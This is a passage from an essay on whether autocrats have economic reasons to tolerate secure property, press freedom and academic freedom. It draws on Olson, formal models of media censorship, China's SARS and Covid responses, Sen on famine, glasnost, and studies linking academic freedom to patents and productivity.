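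The government tolerated this partly because it had other courts for the people it feared most. Emergency State Security Courts tried opponents with no appeal to ordinary judges. The Supreme Constitutional Court upheld this arrangement in 1984 and summarily dismissed 41 more challenges six months later. In the 1990s the government also began to try civilians before military officers whom the president and the defence minister appointed for two-year terms. It first tried people accused of terrorism this way, but soon added members of moderate Islamist groups. The constitutional court kept putting off a ruling on these trials.

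Moustafa regards the court's restraint as an important reason it survived. But its other rulings increasingly constrained the government, which eventually reversed most of the gains the court and its allies had made. The custom of promoting the most senior judge to chief justice, which had helped keep the court independent, broke down in 2001.

Egypt is the best evidence that protection for property can spread to critics. It also supports Olson's warning about autocrats, because the protection lasted only while the ruler found it worthwhile.

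### Property for people who stay quiet

Someone who agrees with Olson could reply that property in such states is secure only for owners who stay out of politics. Suppose the factory owner faces a 2% yearly risk of seizure if he keeps quiet and a 10% risk if he funds an opposition party. The factory is worth 125 to him in the first case and about 63 in the second, so funding the opposition costs him about half its value. Property that an owner can keep only by staying quiet isn't secure in Olson's sense.

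The standard example is Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who in 2003 was the richest man in Russia and the head of the oil company Yukos. He funded opposition parties and complained about official corruption to President Vladimir Putin at a televised meeting. The authorities arrested him that October. A court convicted him of fraud and tax evasion in 2005, and he stayed in prison until Putin pardoned him in 2013. Meanwhile the state sent Yukos enormous tax bills and auctioned its main production unit, which ended up with the state oil company Rosneft.

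The motive is open to dispute. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found several violations of his rights but held that he had not proved that the prosecution was political. The state might simply have wanted the oil, in which case staying silent might not have protected him.

Even if his politics were the cause, the case is evidence against the idea that quiet owners are safe. Yukos had many small shareholders who had criticised nobody, and they lost their investment too. So an owner's security depends on everyone he is in business with staying quiet too. He also has to guess what will count as politics over the life of the factory. If that uncertainty raises the yearly risk for quiet owners from 2% to 5%, the factory is again worth only 91 and he doesn't build it.

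Property that is secure only for owners who don't oppose the government can still be secure enough for growth. A foreign hotel chain that never meant to fund an opposition party loses nothing by agreeing not to, and it will invest if the rules on what counts as opposition are clear and stable. Singapore kept those rules fairly clear, whereas Nazi Germany's rulers changed them whenever they liked. The reply therefore shows that critics' property is insecure under such governments, but not that investment as a whole requires free criticism.

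### One or two rulers

Olson accepted that a poor country can grow very fast under a strong dictator with good policies. He expected only one or two good reigns, because nobody could be sure who the successors would be. He also thought it no accident that the countries with the highest incomes and good economic performance across generations were all stable democracies.

*Economically Benevolent Dictators* (2011) examined three autocracies that grew quickly: Augusto Pinochet's Chile, Park Chung-Hee's South Korea, and China from Deng Xiaoping onwards. Each government persuaded investors that it was committed to growth, and the comparison suggests that there are several alternatives to an impartial judiciary. That weakens Olson's premise about courts, but Chile and South Korea fit his prediction about time, since both became democracies before their growth had to survive a long line of dictators.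 (China's growth has continued under several leaders.)

Singapore is harder for Olson to explain. Income per head was about 500 US dollars at independence in 1965 and passed 80,000 this decade, well above Britain's, though inflation accounts for part of the rise. Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister until 1990, Goh Chok Tong until 2004 and Lee Hsien Loong until 2024, when Lawrence Wong took over. If each of them counts as a ruler, the growth has lasted about twice as long as he expected.

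The count is debatable, because Lee Kuan Yew stayed in the cabinet until 2011 and Lee Hsien Loong is his son. On a stricter count, Singapore has had little more than one family in charge, and the real test began when Lee Hsien Loong stepped down as prime minister in 2024. One could also deny that Singapore is an autocracy, since opposition parties contest elections and win seats. Either way, Singapore is evidence against the claim that secure property needs free critics, because it has had secure property for decades without them.

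Singapore is a single city-state, and people discuss it because it succeeded. It also depends heavily on foreign companies that could make their next investment elsewhere, which may restrain its government in roughly the way that rival factions restrained the English Crown. This restraint applies mostly to matters those companies care about.

The ruling party seems to have solved the problem that worried Olson most, uncertainty over succession. It chooses and prepares a successor before the old leader goes, so investors deal with an organisation that expects to outlive any prime minister. This gives the party a reason to protect property for the long term, but in the simplest speech model it also gives the party more future power to lose by tolerating dissent.

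## Criticism as a check on the ruler's own officials

A ruler who lives on taxes depends on officials to raise output, and their interests differ from his. If he orders a canal and the engineer in charge lets it silt up, the engineer will report that the water is flowing. The ruler loses revenue every year until somebody tells him the truth, and a farmer's complaint in a newspaper may be the easiest way for him to learn it.

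Most dictators would rather learn about the canal from the secret police, who don't tell the public. The economists Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2007), in *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, explained why this often fails. An official who has done badly can bribe the police to hide the evidence. Suppose the engineer loses 5 if the ruler finds out. He will pay the police up to 5 for their silence, so the ruler has to pay them more than 5 for each report of bad work. Competing newspapers are harder to silence, because the engineer would have to bribe every editor, and any editor who refused would have the story to himself.

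Some dictators have made several secret services spy on each other. Egorov and colleagues give Idi Amin of Uganda and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines as examples. Rivalry makes collusion harder, but it costs money, slows everything down and makes leaks more likely.

### A model of the ruler's choice

*Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) models a ruler's choice between free media and censorship. The ruler receives an income R from oil or other natural resources, plus a share t of what the rest of the economy produces. He chooses a policy, which is right with probability v. Officials then either work hard, which lowers their own payoff by c, or shirk. Output is high (AH) if the policy is right and the officials work, and low (AL) otherwise.

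If the media are free, they publish the results, so the ruler can pay officials for success. An official who works succeeds with probability v, so a bonus of c/v is just enough to make the work worthwhile, and it costs the ruler c on average. But the public reads the same news. When officials are working and output is still low, citizens can infer that the ruler chose the wrong policy, and they overthrow him. He therefore keeps his income only with probability v:

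Value of free media = v(R + tAH) − c

Under censorship he has no reliable report to base a bonus on, so officials shirk and output is low. The public also has less chance of discovering his mistakes. Let a be the strength of elections, meaning the probability that they expose a wrong policy and remove him. He stays in power if elections fail to do their job (probability 1 − a) or if they work and his policy was right (probability av):

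Value of censorship = (av + 1 − a)(R + tAL)

He allows free media if the first value is at least as large as the second. Collecting the terms in R gives

R ≤ [t(vAH − (av + 1 − a)AL) − c] / [(1 − a)(1 − v)]

The top of the fraction is what he would gain from free media if he had no oil. The bottom is how much free media raise his probability of losing power. Suppose that v = 0.9, t = 0.4, AH = 100, AL = 60, c = 2 and a = 0 (no meaningful elections). Free media then raise his expected income by 10 before counting oil, but add a 10% chance of losing everything. The limit is 10/0.1 = 100.

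| Resource income R | Value of free media | Value of censorship |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 24 |
| 50 | 79 | 74 |
| 100 | 124 | 124 |
| 200 | 214 | 224 |

Oil doesn't change what officials can achieve, but it gives the ruler more to lose. With an income of 200 from oil, he would rather put up with lazy officials than take the risk.

In the simplest speech model, the ruler's tax share made no difference to whether he allowed speech. Here it does. If he took 60% of output instead of 40%, the limit would rise from 100 to 160, and if he took only 20%, it would fall to 40. The reason is that better officials raise his tax revenue but not his oil income. For criticism of officials, then, Olson's reasoning does carry over from roads to speech, at least while the ruler depends on his subjects' work. (A ruler whose subjects produced nothing taxable would have no use for such a press.)

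A larger v also raises the limit. A ruler who is right 95% of the time allows free media up to an oil income of 240, while one who is right less than 65% of the time censors even without oil. This is unfortunate, because the countries whose rulers make the most mistakes have the most to gain from hearing about those mistakes.

The two formulas cover a single period, but as in the speech model, future years in office give the ruler more to lose. If those years were worth 150 to him, they would have the same effect as an oil income of 150, and he would censor even with no oil.

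The model probably exaggerates the danger of bad news, because many rulers survive public failures. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) similarly assumes that citizens revolt once they conclude that a dictator is incompetent. If bad news brought the ruler down only half the time, the limit in the example would rise from 100 to 224. Stronger elections also raise the limit. It is 224 at a = 0.5, and at a = 1 censorship gives the ruler no protection, so he allows free media however much oil he has.

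### Oil and press freedom

The model therefore predicts less media freedom in countries with more oil, mainly where elections are weak. Egorov and colleagues tested this with data on many countries over several years. They used country fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between countries, such as religion or colonial history, so the estimate depends on changes within each country.

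In the 2007 version of the study, 10% larger oil reserves were associated with media freedom scores 0.4 points lower on a 100-point scale. This is a small effect for an ordinary change in reserves. If the relationship is logarithmic, doubling a country's reserves is associated with a loss of about 3 points, and a tenfold increase with a loss of about 10. The effect was especially strong in less democratic countries, and the economists found none in mature democracies.

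Oil-rich countries might have censored media simply because they are less democratic, so Egorov and colleagues controlled for democracy, using either its current level or its level in earlier years. The result held. Dictators might also use oil money to buy off citizens who would otherwise demand a free press. Any source of money should do for that, so they also controlled for income per head, the size of government and inequality, and the oil effect remained. Governments can exaggerate their oil reserves, but measuring oil by production instead gave an effect of the same size.

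Petrova (2007), in *Inequality and Media Capture*, found less media freedom in more unequal countries and argued that the rich pay to influence what the media publish. The effect of inequality was stronger in democracies, so it can't explain why the oil effect appears mostly outside them.

The data fit the model, but they don't show what dictators were thinking. A ruler might censor more after an oil discovery because he has more to lose, even if he never valued the press as a check on officials. The 2007 version gives some support to the idea that the press acts as such a check, since media freedom was associated with better bureaucracy even within the same country over time. It also names Singapore among the resource-poor autocracies that built effective bureaucracies, but Singapore did so with a tightly controlled press, so a free press is evidently not the only way to get honest work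 out of officials.

### Permission with a limit

In this model the media are either free or censored. A ruler could do better by letting newspapers expose a corrupt mayor but stopping them before readers learned how many mayors were corrupt. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, argued that China's government did roughly this, allowing investigative reports on lower officials and adjusting the amount to the level of social tension.

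An earlier draft, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2009), explains the mechanism. Suppose a country has 100 counties, and people in an unhappy county would join a revolt if they thought at least 40 counties were unhappy. The government lets newspapers report on up to 15 unhappy counties. In a good year, 10 counties are unhappy, newspapers report on all 10, and readers correctly conclude that a revolt would fail. In a bad year, 50 are unhappy, but newspapers report on only 15. Readers can tell that the true number is at least 15, but it could easily be 20, so they don't revolt.

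Officials still have a reason to behave, because each troubled county has some chance of appearing in the news. In the bad year that chance is only 30%, so the government has to impose harsher punishments on the officials it catches. It also punishes some honest officials, since a recession can ruin a county whose mayor never took a bribe. The limit also keeps the government from learning about the other 35 counties, because nobody reports them to the government either.

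Lorentzen describes a Chinese press that fits this pattern. In 1994 China's main state broadcaster began a prime-time programme that investigated official corruption. In 2000 the newspaper *Southern Weekend* revealed that whole villages in Henan had caught HIV through unsafe blood donation. Local officials often profited from this trade. In 2007 a television journalist exposed the enslavement of as many as a thousand people in brick kilns. Reporters understood they should stick to low-level officials and problems the government could solve. China was holding 29 journalists in prison in 2007, more than any other country.

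The limits also changed over time. The party's Central Propaganda Department often let journalists cover a scandal for a while and then told them to stop, sometimes only by word of mouth. Producers of one investigative programme reportedly had a quota for negative stories. Many observers thought that brave reporters were exploiting loopholes before the censors caught up. Lorentzen doubts this because loopholes offered little protection when the department could dismiss editors without giving a formal reason. His explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from interviews and also fits censors reacting late to embarrassing stories.

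The freedom in this arrangement is narrow. Reporters may describe what went wrong in one county, but they may not ask whether the party's monopoly on power made it likely. The government can withdraw permission halfway through a story. Public organising remains off limits, as King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*.

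Within those limits, the ruler has a reason to protect critics, not just tolerate them. A mayor who can jail any reporter who visits his county has nothing to fear from the press. If the ruler wants the story, he has to keep the mayor's police away from the reporter, just as Feng kept other bandits away from his farmers. The protection ends once the ruler has learned what he wanted to know, so investigative journalists remain at risk.

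It can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the reporters. In an extension of his model, Lorentzen showed that information a government can't control, such as news on the internet, may lead it to reduce media freedom. If people already know about 10 unhappy counties from social media, the newspapers can safely add only 5 more.

Chinese journalism did lose ground. In January 2013 hundreds of people protested outside the offices of *Southern Weekend*'s publisher after propaganda officials rewrote the paper's New Year editorial, which had called for constitutional government. Bandurski and Fang (2020), in *Introduction*, treat the protest as a pivotal event in the paper's rise and fall. The protest also suggests why a ruler might worry about watchdogs. Journalists who spend years exposing mayors may come to think the country needs a constitution that binds its rulers.

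According to *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020), the Chinese state once gave reporters some leeway on economic issues but later restricted that coverage too, and arrested people who reported bad economic news. Large companies also pressed the state to censor negative reports about themselves. A government that wanted only economic output would presumably have allowed most of those reports.

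Newer technology may let a ruler choose who reads criticism as well as how much of it appears. *Segment and Rule* (Heo and Zerbini 2026) models a regime that makes censored websites slightly harder to reach, so only its opponents make the effort. The regime gets more compliance this way than from full censorship, because its opponents comply when independent sources report good news, while its supporters see only propaganda.

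### Two epidemics

A ruler's encompassing interest should clearly favor stopping an epidemic, since it kills taxpayers and closes factories, and the ruler has no ideological reason to tolerate it. Early warnings come from doctors, but the officials who will be blamed for the outbreak are the most likely to suppress them.

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) infected more than 5,300 people in China and killed 349, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). Local authorities knew of it in November 2002, but, as Egorov and colleagues recount, little happened until at least the end of March 2003. Beijing hospitals hid patients or moved them elsewhere when World Health Organization officials visited. Egorov and colleagues attribute this to officials having no free press to fear.

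That is only part of the explanation. When the World Health Organization issued a global warning on 15 March, China's propaganda department banned the media from reporting it. By then the central government could hardly claim to be unaware of the outbreak. In the same Institute of Medicine volume, the political scientist Yanzhong Huang argued that China's early resistance to international help came mostly from how its central government works.

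China then tried to get the information without the press. It built a system through which hospitals were supposed to report dangerous infections directly to the national authorities. Covid-19 therefore hit a country that had spent years improving its disease surveillance, as Yang (2026) notes in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*

In Wuhan the system failed where local officials could interfere with it. According to a news report preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to articles, hospitals treating the first clusters in December 2019 deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the national system. The central health authorities first learned of the outbreak from two internal documents leaked online. One of the doctors, Ai Fen, had warned colleagues about the illness. The International Bar Association's *Wuhan's whistleblowers*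 reports that her hospital ordered her not to discuss it with anyone, including her husband.

Local officials dispute parts of this account. They say they passed the information on promptly at the end of December, and Nautilus' *What Really Inflamed the Coronavirus Epidemic* also says they warned their superiors on 29 December. But Good Authority points out that the authorities gave one doctor an award for getting her hospital to report cases that day, which implies that earlier cases had gone unreported. A senior official at China's national disease control centre also said the reporting system had been slow to start.

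Either way, Beijing knew something was wrong by 31 December, when it sent experts to Wuhan, but it did not begin its national campaign until 20 January. Local officials were partly responsible for the delay, since members of the expert teams complained that hospitals and health officials would not fully cooperate, according to Echowall. But China Leadership Monitor also faults the first central teams for failing to see how serious the outbreak was, and notes that the central government punished only local officials.

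The delay did serious harm. The NZ Herald cites one study that found that strong action a week earlier in January could have cut infections by two-thirds, and another that found that action three weeks earlier could have cut them by 95%. Both studies estimate the effect of earlier action, which earlier publication might not have produced. Italy, Britain and the United States had a free press and several more weeks of warning, and they still reacted late.

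Even so, Wuhan shows a problem with allowing only useful criticism. A ruler can't decide which doctor is spreading panic and which is giving a warning, so he leaves it to local officials. As Yang explains in *Wuhan officials tried to cover up covid-19*, local authorities control information whenever they see a threat of instability. The powers they need to silence dissidents also let them hide their own failures. Unless he can find censors who never censor for their own benefit, a ruler who wants a check on his officials has to give up some of his control over dissent.

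### Famine and a free press

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He reasoned that a free press gives early warning that people are starving, and elections give the government a reason to act.

Sen's main contrast was with China, where a famine killed perhaps 30 million people between 1958 and 1961. Local officials had competed to report record harvests, and at the worst point the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. In 1962 Mao told party officials that without democracy the leadership could not know what was happening at lower levels. Sen noted that Mao was defending democracy purely as a source of information.

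It is also the only part of Sen's argument that an autocrat has reason to accept. Olson's ruler would want to know about a famine because it kills taxpayers. But he has no reason to want the elections that would punish him for one, and without them the information may not be enough. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter about the failures of his economic policy. Mao purged him and launched a campaign against others who shared his doubts.

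Critics of Sen point to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. Defenders can reply that these democracies were new and weak and that far fewer people died than in China, though this risks defining a functioning democracy as one that has avoided famine. Sen accepted that a free press does much less about ordinary malnutrition, which seldom makes the news. With Jean Drèze, he calculated that because India's everyday death rate was higher than China's, as many extra people died in India every eight years as had died in China's famine.

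The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) studied Indian states from 1958 to 1992 and found that state governments gave more relief after crop failures and floods where newspaper circulation was higher. But those governments also faced elections, so the study can't show whether they gave more because newspapers informed them of the need or because they feared losing votes.

The Bengal famine of 1943 comes closer to showing the effect of the press without elections, since Indians could not vote out their British rulers. The authorities played down the famine until a Calcutta newspaper, *The Statesman*, published photographs of the starving and then fierce editorials. Sen credits the paper with forcing the government to begin serious relief. The separation is incomplete, however, because the officials in India answered to an elected Parliament in London.

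### Glasnost

When Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in 1985, he wanted to reform an economy whose managers and officials hid their failures and resisted change. His policy of glasnost, or openness, encouraged newspapers to expose these failures. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 made the need for openness obvious, because Soviet officials admitted the accident only two days later, after the news had spread abroad.

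The price of oil, the Soviet Union's main export, also fell sharply in 1986, just before Gorbachev extended glasnost on a large scale. Egorov and colleagues think the two events may be connected. Their model predicts greater openness in this situation, since Gorbachev had less oil money to lose and more need of a productive economy. This is only one case, however, and he had many other reasons to want reform.

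Gorbachev soon lost control of what the press discussed. By 1988 newspapers were writing about Stalin's crimes, which had little to do with how well factory managers were doing their jobs. In October 1989 the popular weekly *Argumenty i Fakty* published a ranking of parliamentary deputies in which the dissident Andrei Sakharov came first. Gorbachev told the editor to resign, but he refused and kept his post. A law of June 1990 abolished censorship. In January 1991, less than a year before the Soviet Union dissolved, the press criticised a deadly crackdown in Lithuania. Gorbachev then proposed suspending the law, but parliament did not agree.

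The press was only one cause of the Soviet Union's collapse. Shops were empty, several republics wanted independence, and Gorbachev had introduced contested elections and was reluctant to keep power by mass violence. But the model with a limit helps explain why his attempt to use critics against officials went wrong. The limit works only if newspapers stick to local failures and stop when the government tells them to, and Gorbachev had encouraged them to attack the same party officials who would have had to enforce any limit.

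China's leaders saw all this happen soon after the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square, and Lorentzen argues that the two experiences forced them to rethink how they controlled society. In the 1990s they allowed investigative reporting, but under a disciplined propaganda department that could stop it.

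## How much of economic growth depends on free inquiry

Gorbachev opened the Soviet press partly because he hoped this would revive the economy. Whether a ruler can reasonably hope for this depends on how much free inquiry adds to output. In the speech model, which uses invented figures, freeing technical inquiry was worthwhile if it added more than half a percentage point to yearly growth, while freeing all speech had to add more than three points. Economists have tried to measure the real gain, mostly by studying universities, where research produces papers and patents that they can count.

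### Academic freedom and patents

*Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest estimate, covering 157 countries between 1900 and 2015. When academic freedom in a country was one standard deviation higher, inventors there filed 41% more patent applications two years later. After allowing for the number of patents, the country's patents also received 29% more citations from other patents five years later, which is a rough measure of their quality.

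The measure of freedom is the Academic Freedom Index, which is based on expert opinion. For the latest edition (2026), 2,357 scholars rated countries on five things: whether academics can choose what to research and teach, share their findings, and speak out in public, whether universities govern themselves, and whether campuses are free of political surveillance. On the question about research, a country gets 0 if scholars in every discipline face constant interference or pressure to censor themselves, and 4 if they face none. A statistical model corrects for strict and lenient raters, combines the answers into a score between 0 and 1, and gives an uncertainty range. One standard deviation is roughly 0.3 on this scale. For comparison, India's score fell by 0.39 between 2011 and 2021.

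Audretsch and colleagues used country fixed effects, as in the study of oil and press freedom, and also controlled for events that affect every country in a given year, such as a world recession. These controls don't rule out the possibility that a government gave universities more freedom because it was worried about a lack of inventions, or that some other reform helped both universities and inventors.

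To deal with this, they used instruments. An instrument is something that affects patents only through its effect on academic freedom. They tried the country's level of democracy five years earlier, its record of democracy over ten years, and two similar measures of past academic freedom. The estimates for patents ranged from 37% to 61%.

### How far to trust the estimate

The democracy instruments keep only the part of academic freedom that rises and falls with democracy. They therefore seem to tie it more closely to freedom in general, although the economists present them as a way to separate the two. If democracy also brings better schools or safer contracts, the estimated effect of academic freedom includes those benefits too. Audretsch and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether democracy affects innovation directly, and they call for studies of sudden political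 changes instead. The citation results are also a concern, since the instrumented estimates of the gain range from 54% to 216%.

The timing is also odd. A new freedom should take years to produce inventions, yet the gain in patents is about 40% in the same year, 41% after two years and 39% after four. This could simply reflect how slowly freedom changes, since a country that is free this year was usually free several years ago. It is also what one would expect if some slow change, such as the growth of a middle class, were behind both freedom and patents. (For citations, the gain does grow with time, which fits the economists' explanation better.)

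The result depends heavily on the country. Among the 25 countries with the most patents, a one-standard-deviation increase in academic freedom was associated with about 115% more patent applications. Among the 82 countries outside the top 75, it was associated with about 5% fewer. *More academic freedom leads to more innovation* (2024), the Technical University of Munich's press release about the study, claims that the results held for countries with very few patents, but the study's own figures contradict this. Academic freedom may increase innovation only where there are laboratories and companies to use it. Researchers writing for Social Science Space (2025) found that academic freedom raised both the quantity and the quality of scientific research in 17 countries between 1981 and 2007, but all 17 already produced a lot of research.

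Taken literally, the main estimate implies that India's loss of academic freedom left its patent applications about a third lower than they would otherwise have been. Applications rose over that decade. They might have risen faster in a freer India, but nobody can observe that. The TUM researchers' prediction that the decline in academic freedom between 2011 and 2021 will reduce global innovation by 4–6% has the same problem.

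American universities may soon provide a better test. In the Academic Freedom Index, experts scored their autonomy at 3.3 out of 4 in 2019 and 1.7 in 2025, and the United States now ranks overall in the same tenth of countries as Singapore. If academic freedom matters as much as Audretsch and colleagues estimate, American invention should suffer within a few years. Even if it does, the cause will be hard to isolate, because the government also froze or cancelled thousands of research grants.

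### From patents to productivity

A ruler gets tax revenue from an invention only if people use it, so he would want to know how free universities affect income. *Academic Freedom, Institutions and Productivity* (Berggren and Bjørnskov, 2021) examines output per worker and total factor productivity in up to 127 countries between 1960 and 2015. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour don't explain, and it rises when people find better ways to use the same machines and workers.

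On average, they found no effect of academic freedom on productivity growth, but they did find one in countries with good courts. They measured the quality of courts by how well a country disciplines corrupt or politically motivated judges. Academic freedom went with faster growth only where courts scored above about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, as they did in roughly a quarter of the cases. With the best courts, one standard deviation more freedom went with more than half a standard deviation more productivity growth.

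Berggren and Bjørnskov explain this by noting that a discovery still has to be turned into a product. A chemist may publish a better way to make fertiliser, but somebody has to build the plant, and investors won't pay for it if they expect to lose it. Free inquiry and secure property therefore do more for growth together than separately. This differs from the connection Olson drew, because in their account the courts protect the businesses that use research and need not protect critics.

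The economists found no significant difference between democracies and electoral autocracies in the economic benefit of academic freedom, nor a larger benefit where several politicians could veto a policy. On this evidence, a ruler who wants growth without an opposition could free his scholars, give companies dependable courts and ignore everyone else. In simple averages, though, democracies with above-median academic freedom were about 70% more productive than other democracies, or 37% more after adjusting for education, while electoral autocracies showed no such difference. These averages don't account for other differences between the countries, and autocracies often exaggerate their growth.

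The gains appeared within five years but did not hold when the economists allowed ten, although I would expect basic research to take longer than five years to reach the market. The economists also had trouble finding good instruments and don't make strong claims about cause. Part of what they measured could be the general boost that follows the fall of a bad government.

Another finding matters at least as much to an autocrat. When a country's neighbours had more academic freedom, its productivity rose about a decade later, but only if its courts were poor. Its companies may have copied the neighbours' inventions or used their published research. A ruler can therefore gain some of the economic benefit of free inquiry without allowing it at home, as long as his engineers can read foreign journals.

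This makes the return to a country's own research smaller than it looks. Suppose a poor country grows by 2% a year, with 0.3 points coming from its own inventions and the rest from schooling, investment and foreign technology. If academic freedom raised the contribution of its inventions by 41%, growth would rise by about 0.12 points, well short of the half point that the ruler in the speech model needed. In a leading country whose own inventions supply a full point of growth, the gain would be 0.41 points, which is much closer. These shares are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that growth from inventions rises in proportion to patents. A ruler may therefore have little reason to free his scholars while the country is catching up, and more reason later, when there is less foreign technology to copy.

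A newer estimate points in the same direction as the others but is weaker evidence. *Economic complexity thrives with academic freedom* (Castro, 2026) covers 139 countries from 1998 to 2022. A country's economic complexity is high when it exports many products that few other countries can make. Going from the bottom of the freedom scale to the top was associated with a gain of 0.61 on the complexity index, or about 0.6 standard deviations. The gain was larger for research (0.75) and smaller for technology (0.37), and it held without single-party states such as China. Castro adjusted for income, education and differences between continents, but not for permanent differences between countries. A comparison between Sweden and Belarus will therefore reflect much more than the freedom of their universities.

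### Democracy and income

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that science advances through criticism and needs an open society to do so. If he was right, a country that becomes democratic should become more inventive. Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017) tested this "Popper hypothesis" in 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. They compared countries that became democratic with countries that didn't and found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, their citations or their originality. Wang and colleagues (2021) later found a link between democracy and the amount of innovation, so the question remains open.

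Democracy seems to raise income. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a country that becomes democratic has an income per head about 20% higher after 25 years than it would otherwise have had. Countries often become democratic during an economic slump, so some of their later growth is recovery. The economists allowed for this by comparing countries with similar recent growth. They also used regional waves of democracy, because events in neighbouring countries can start a change of regime for reasons unrelated to the home economy.

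They traced the gain to investment, schooling, economic reform, public services and less unrest. Olson's ruler could also supply most of these, which helps explain how democracy could raise income without raising patents.

The estimated 20% gain from democracy over 25 years adds about 0.7 points to yearly growth during that period, well short of the three points a year needed to offset the added risk of free speech in the speech model. If the whole 20% came at once, it would be enough for the impatient ruler, who needed 18%, but not for the patient one, who needed 60%. Spread over 25 years, it would be too little for either. The risk in the model is invented, so a real ruler who faced a much smaller one might still gain from allowing free speech. But the estimate covers everything that democracy brings, including elections, so the gain from open dissent alone is probably smaller.

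### The cost of censorship

Studies of censorship can show what a country loses when it silences people, without relying on expert ratings of freedom. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) studied scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, a period in which the Catholic Church began to ban books. At first, the authors it censored were better than the rest, judging by their published work, but the gap shrank over time. The economists fitted a model to this pattern and concluded that censorship reduced the average output of Italian scholars by about 30%, measured in logarithms.

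About half of the loss came from books that scholars could no longer read, and the other half came from talented people moving into safer subjects. A ruler who counts only the books he bans will miss the second half, because the people who would have written new ones became lawyers or theologians instead. The 30% estimate comes from a model and depends on its assumptions about how scholars choose their subjects.

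The Spanish Inquisition put people on trial as well as banning books. Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021) used records of more than 67,000 of its trials to compare Spanish towns today. Where the Inquisition was more active, people now have lower incomes, less education and less trust in each other. Inquisitors partly financed themselves by confiscating property, which gave them a reason to prefer rich places, so it is less likely that they simply went to places that were already poor.

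Economists have estimated that Spain's income per head would be about 4% higher today if the Inquisition had never existed. This loss may combine the effects of fear, lost trust and lost learning, so it is hard to say how much of it came from suppressing inquiry. A permanent loss of 4% is large for the people of Spain, but because it was spread over centuries, it would have given a ruler in 1600 only a weak reason to stop. The Inquisition was an enormous moral wrong, and a ruler's interest in economic output was poor protection against it.

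Censorship can also hurt people the censors did not mean to silence. China blocked Google mainly to control political information, but engineers used it too. Zheng and Wang (2020) found that after the block, Chinese inventors drew less on knowledge far from their own fields, and that this made their inventions less valuable. This is probably the clearest case of a liberty that a ruler sees as political but researchers use as an ordinary tool. The finding concerns how widely inventors searched, though, and is only weak evidence about growth as a whole. Chinese companies could also use other search engines or get around the block, so a stricter one might have done more harm.

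### Research that makes a ruler safer

Some research makes the ruler safer, but the estimates so far consider only research's possible effect on output. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China by combining records of local protests, police purchases and new software.

After protests, local police bought more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras. The weather made it possible to test whether the software worked, since people are more likely to protest in some kinds of weather than in others. Weather that favoured protests led to fewer of them where the police had already bought a lot of the software than where they had bought less. Software bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that the surveillance itself mattered.

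The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of nearly 49%. Some were for commercial customers, and the company was about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues suggest that government data helped, because a company that trains software on police footage can apply what it learns to products for shops. They found no sign that other AI companies lost out.

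In the speech model, ruling was worth 909 to the patient ruler when technical inquiry was free and the hazard was 2.5%. If surveillance software brought the hazard back down to 2%, ruling would be worth 1,000 to him, even if the software added nothing to output. He would therefore gladly fund this kind of research, and it would make it easier for him to suppress everyone else.

Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI or that its success in AI comes mainly from repression, and they describe most of the new products as small improvements. Their comparison also doesn't show whether the same engineers would have invented more in a freer country. Still, it is good evidence that repression and innovation don't always conflict.

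China's wider record is harder to interpret. It is in the bottom tenth of the Academic Freedom Index, and since 2013 every university department has been required to have a leader appointed by the party, as Audretsch and colleagues report. Yet China received about half of the world's patent applications in 2024, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and its scientists contribute more than Americans to the leading natural-science journals in the Nature Index, a widely used count of research papers. China's science and exports are harder to dismiss than its patent count, which is inflated because local governments paid people to file applications. The national patent office began to end these subsidies in 2021.

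China's record therefore refutes the claim that a country needs free universities to invent at the frontier, but not the weaker claim that freedom helps. China has very many engineers, spends heavily on research and can learn from laboratories abroad, so it could lose a good deal to censorship and still lead in many fields. The freedom index also averages over all disciplines. A Chinese battery engineer may work with much less interference than a historian of the 1959 famine, in which case the country's low score understates the freedom that matters most for patents.

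### Which freedoms researchers need

The five parts of the index allow a rough comparison between technical inquiry and the liberties around it. Audretsch and colleagues estimated the effect of each part separately. The table converts their results into the percentage gain associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each freedom.

| Freedom | Patent applications | Citations |
|---|---|---|
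| To choose research and teaching | 45% | 36% |
| To exchange and publish findings | 44% | 30% |
| From political surveillance on campus | 44% | 30% |
| Of universities to govern themselves | 35% | 22% |
| To speak publicly, including against government policy | 18% | 28% |

Public criticism has less than half the effect of research freedom on the number of patents, which fits the idea that the return comes mostly from technical inquiry. The difference is much smaller for citations. Neither result is conclusive, because the five freedoms usually rise and fall together. A country that lets professors criticise its policies nearly always lets them choose their research too, so even the 18% estimated for public criticism might be due to research freedom. Berggren and Bjørnskov likewise found that the freedoms to research, teach and exchange ideas accounted for most of the effect on productivity.

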